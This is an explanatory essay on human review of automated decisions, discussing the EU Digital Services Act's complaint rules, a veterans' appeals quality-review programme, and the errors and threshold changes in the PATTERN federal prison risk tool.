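Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge content moderation decisions. A platform must decide their complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave those decisions to software alone. In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman argue that this doesn't oblige a person to read every complaint. They say that "supervision" leaves room for a higher-level role, and that Recital 58, which explains Article 20, requires human review of complaint-handling "systems" rather than of each complaint.

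A user's lawyer could reply that Article 20 uses the word "decisions", and that a recital can't weaken the article it explains. On that reading, a human must take some part in each decision on a complaint. The wording supports both readings, so the argument depends largely on what human review is supposed to achieve.

Griffin and Stallman think human review's main purposes are to improve the system and to explain decisions to users. Overworked moderators with strict quotas do neither well, and giving them more files would lead to more rubber-stamping. A smaller, better-paid group of policy experts could read representative samples instead. They would need to know what triggered each flag, and their findings would have to be used to change the software. For instance, if the software had mistaken news reports about terrorism for recruitment propaganda, the experts would identify features that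 distinguish the two.

A person would still fully review each of the most serious decisions, such as removing a whole account, with narrow exceptions for cases like spam. If the software was wrong, the reviewer should also correct the training examples that caused the mistake.

Under their approach, a user whose case is less serious and falls outside the sample may never get her post back. That may be tolerable for a hidden comment but not for Holt's rent money, so a benefits agency that used the approach would have to treat a refusal as one of the most serious decisions. A platform should also sample posts that nobody complained about, or it will learn only about users who complain.

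### Quality review that changed nothing

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits such as disability payments, tried something similar for years. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) describes how the board picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions at random. Full-time staff lawyers read them and, when they found a legal error, wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. The board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases that courts sent back.

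Claimants appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at indistinguishable rates, and courts sent both back equally often, according to a summary by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Because the selection was random, the two groups were alike on average. If review had fixed the errors that lead courts to return cases, courts should have returned fewer of the reviewed ones.

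The comparison doesn't by itself explain why. The lawyers may have used a more forgiving standard than the courts, or judges may not have made the corrections that mattered. The board still emphasised an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent in annual reports and congressional hearings, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had been the board's head of quality review.

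Griffin and Stallman's experts could also produce a misleadingly reassuring percentage. But Griffin and Stallman want findings from the sample to change the system, whereas the veterans' programme mostly tried to correct drafts one at a time. Random selection did let outsiders discover that the programme had failed.

Ames and colleagues recommend combining quality review with pressure from courts and from the people affected, because neither outside control nor internal management has been enough by itself. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), which draws on a study of several agencies, concludes that no single design suits them all. Each agency has to decide whose work to review, how to select cases, at what stage to review them, and what standard to apply. The standard may matter most for a threshold, because an auditor who checks only whether Holt's reviewer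 followed the manual will never see a problem with the threshold of 70.

The board still checks a random sample of drafts every month and tracks what happens to its decisions in court. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, has since found shortfalls in how the board calculates its published accuracy rate.

### Retesting PATTERN

The US First Step Act of 2018 lets people in federal prison earn time towards early release by taking part in courses and work. Those with eligible offences earn 10 days for every 30 days of participation. They earn 15 if a risk tool classes them as minimum or low risk and their risk hasn't risen over two assessments. Over 360 days of participation, a person below the risk threshold can therefore earn 180 days instead of 120.

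The tool, called PATTERN, adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record, misconduct in prison and courses completed. Men and women each have one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending, and a person's final category is the higher of the two results. The Federal Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, and the Act requires the Justice Department to review it and publish the results every year.

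The National Institute of Justice, the department's research arm, hired two outside academics, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for the first review, which appeared in January 2021. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), published that December, describes their findings. The developers had meant to count completed courses but had counted participation, and they had treated each day of work in a prison factory as a separate completed programme. Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 possible weights and would move about 4 percent of people in custody across the line that affects time credits.

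The instructions for staff also contained misprints. Men needed a score below 9 on the general scale to count as minimum risk, but one misprint in the manual put the threshold at 11. The Bureau reassessed 1,745 people whose categories were wrong because of the misprints.

Researchers found a different problem when they compared the categories staff had worked out by hand with those a computer calculated. More than 20 percent didn't match. Staff had recorded only the final category in the database, so investigators had to collect paper files to find out why. Staff had been introducing errors when they did the arithmetic, and the Bureau remedied this by automating the scoring in the summer of 2021.

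In January 2022, NPR reported that about 14,000 people had been put in the wrong category (WUNC, *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release*, 2022). The ACLU complained to the Justice Department that the department's reports kept finding new errors, and urged it to consider whether the tool worked at all.

#### What the tests could and couldn't show

On the corrected data, PATTERN usually scored people who reoffended above people who didn't, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79 in most tests. But a tool can rank people well and still have its threshold in the wrong place, as the National Institute of Justice acknowledges. The reviewers therefore also counted reoffending above and below the threshold. About two-thirds of the men classed as medium or high risk on the general scale returned to prison or were arrested again within three years.

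Among women who scored 35, the lowest medium-risk score, 54 percent of white women reoffended, compared with 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women. The difference was smaller when averaged over all scores, so a review that reported only the average would have understated the problem at the threshold, where it did the most harm.

The reviewers also looked for drift. The share of people with a misconduct report rose from 26 percent among those released in 2009–2013, whose records the developers used, to 37 percent among those released in 2016. Part of the rise may come from the data, which mostly exclude anyone admitted before September 2006. The early groups therefore contain few people with long sentences, who have more time to be reported for misconduct. The tool's risk ranking remained accurate despite the rise, but its tendency to overestimate Black men's general risk grew from no measurable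 amount in 2014–2015 to 2 percent in 2016 and 3 percent in 2017.

Missing outcomes were a problem here too. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly didn't have to send arrest records to the national system. Native Americans' criminal histories could therefore be incomplete, which would make their scores too low, and some reoffending could go unrecorded. An arrest also isn't proof of a crime. People who later advised the department suggested counting convictions instead.

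None of this established what share of prisoners should get the extra credits. The reviewers set the thresholds for the corrected version to reproduce the old shares as closely as possible. Earlier revisions had also kept those shares about the same. The developers first set high risk at 1.66 times the average reoffending rate and later at 1.5 times, with roughly the same proportion of people in the category. The reviewers inferred that the developers had chosen the multipliers to produce the proportions they wanted. The thresholds were expressed as levels of risk but worked more like target shares, such as Virginia's 25 percent.

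#### The Attorney General's change

In April 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland adopted the corrected version with different thresholds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives his reasons as reducing racial disparities and letting more people earn credits while protecting public safety. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, reproduces the score sheets that applied from 7 May 2022. On the women's general scale, they compare with the reviewers' proposal as follows:

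| Category | Proposed in December 2021 | In force from May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 or below | 7 or below |
| Low | 11 to 34 | 8 to 38 |
| Medium | 35 to 51 | 39 to 52 |
| High | 52 or above | 53 or above |

A woman who scored 36 could now earn 15 days a month instead of 10 if her violence score was also low enough. According to NPR (2022), the department expected many more Black and Hispanic men to qualify. The disparities the department measured narrowed for every group except Hispanic women, whose ratio to white women stayed the same.

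The change didn't make the scores more accurate. The reviewers estimated that a Black woman's general score would have to fall by about six points to indicate the same risk as a white woman's. Garland raised the threshold by four points for everyone, which helped many Black women but didn't change that difference. Separate thresholds by race could remove it but would raise constitutional objections. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) found that PATTERN still overestimated the general risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

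That review also could not test the new thresholds, because it followed people released in the year to September 2018, before PATTERN existed, and calculated what their scores would have been. Someone released in June 2022 would not complete a three-year follow-up until June 2025. The reviewers added one- and two-year results, and the tool predicted those too, so shorter follow-ups could give earlier warning.

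The reviews have also become less frequent. Two came out in 2021 and the third in March 2023, and the National Institute of Justice published the fourth in August 2024. In January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed no later ones. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department's 2025 inventory classes PATTERN as "high-impact" AI in use since July 2025. The Bureau started scoring people five years before that, so the inventory date may be a mistake. If it refers to a new version, none of the listed reviews covers that version.

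### When to review early, and who can order a change

A yearly review is too slow for a fault like Holt's, which could affect claimants every month. Her agency could agree in advance to start an early review when:

- the number of flags changes by a fifth for two months running;
- the tribunal reverses three refusals for the same reason;
- a sample near the threshold shows a share of wrong claims outside the range the council accepted;
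- one group's share of wrongful flags pulls away from the others';
- anyone changes the data source, the software, the default or the time allowed for each file.

A trigger based on a small sample can go off by chance. If one unflagged claim in 60 is wrong, a monthly check of 75 unflagged files will find 1.25 errors on average. By chance alone, it will find three or more about one month in eight, but five or more only about once in nine years. An agency that reacted whenever a check found three errors would soon stop taking the trigger seriously.

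The head of fraud control should be able to order a review, but she chose 70 and may not want to learn that it was a mistake, so the city's auditor or ombudsman should be able to order one without her consent. Only the council could still move the threshold outside the approved range, but fixing a proven error shouldn't have to wait for that kind of approval. The prison service corrected its misprints quickly, but went on using weights it knew to be wrong until the Attorney General approved the new version, 15 months after the first review.

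Someone also needs the power to suspend a default during a review. Until the council decides, the auditor could order the agency to pay flagged claims that no one has opened after 30 days, instead of refusing them. The agency would then pay some claims it should refuse, so the order should have an end date.

Finally, whoever changes a threshold or repairs a fault should have to reopen the decisions made under it, as the Bureau did for the 1,745 prisoners. Otherwise, last year's claimants would still have to appeal for their rent supplement, even though the next baker with back pay would get hers on time.
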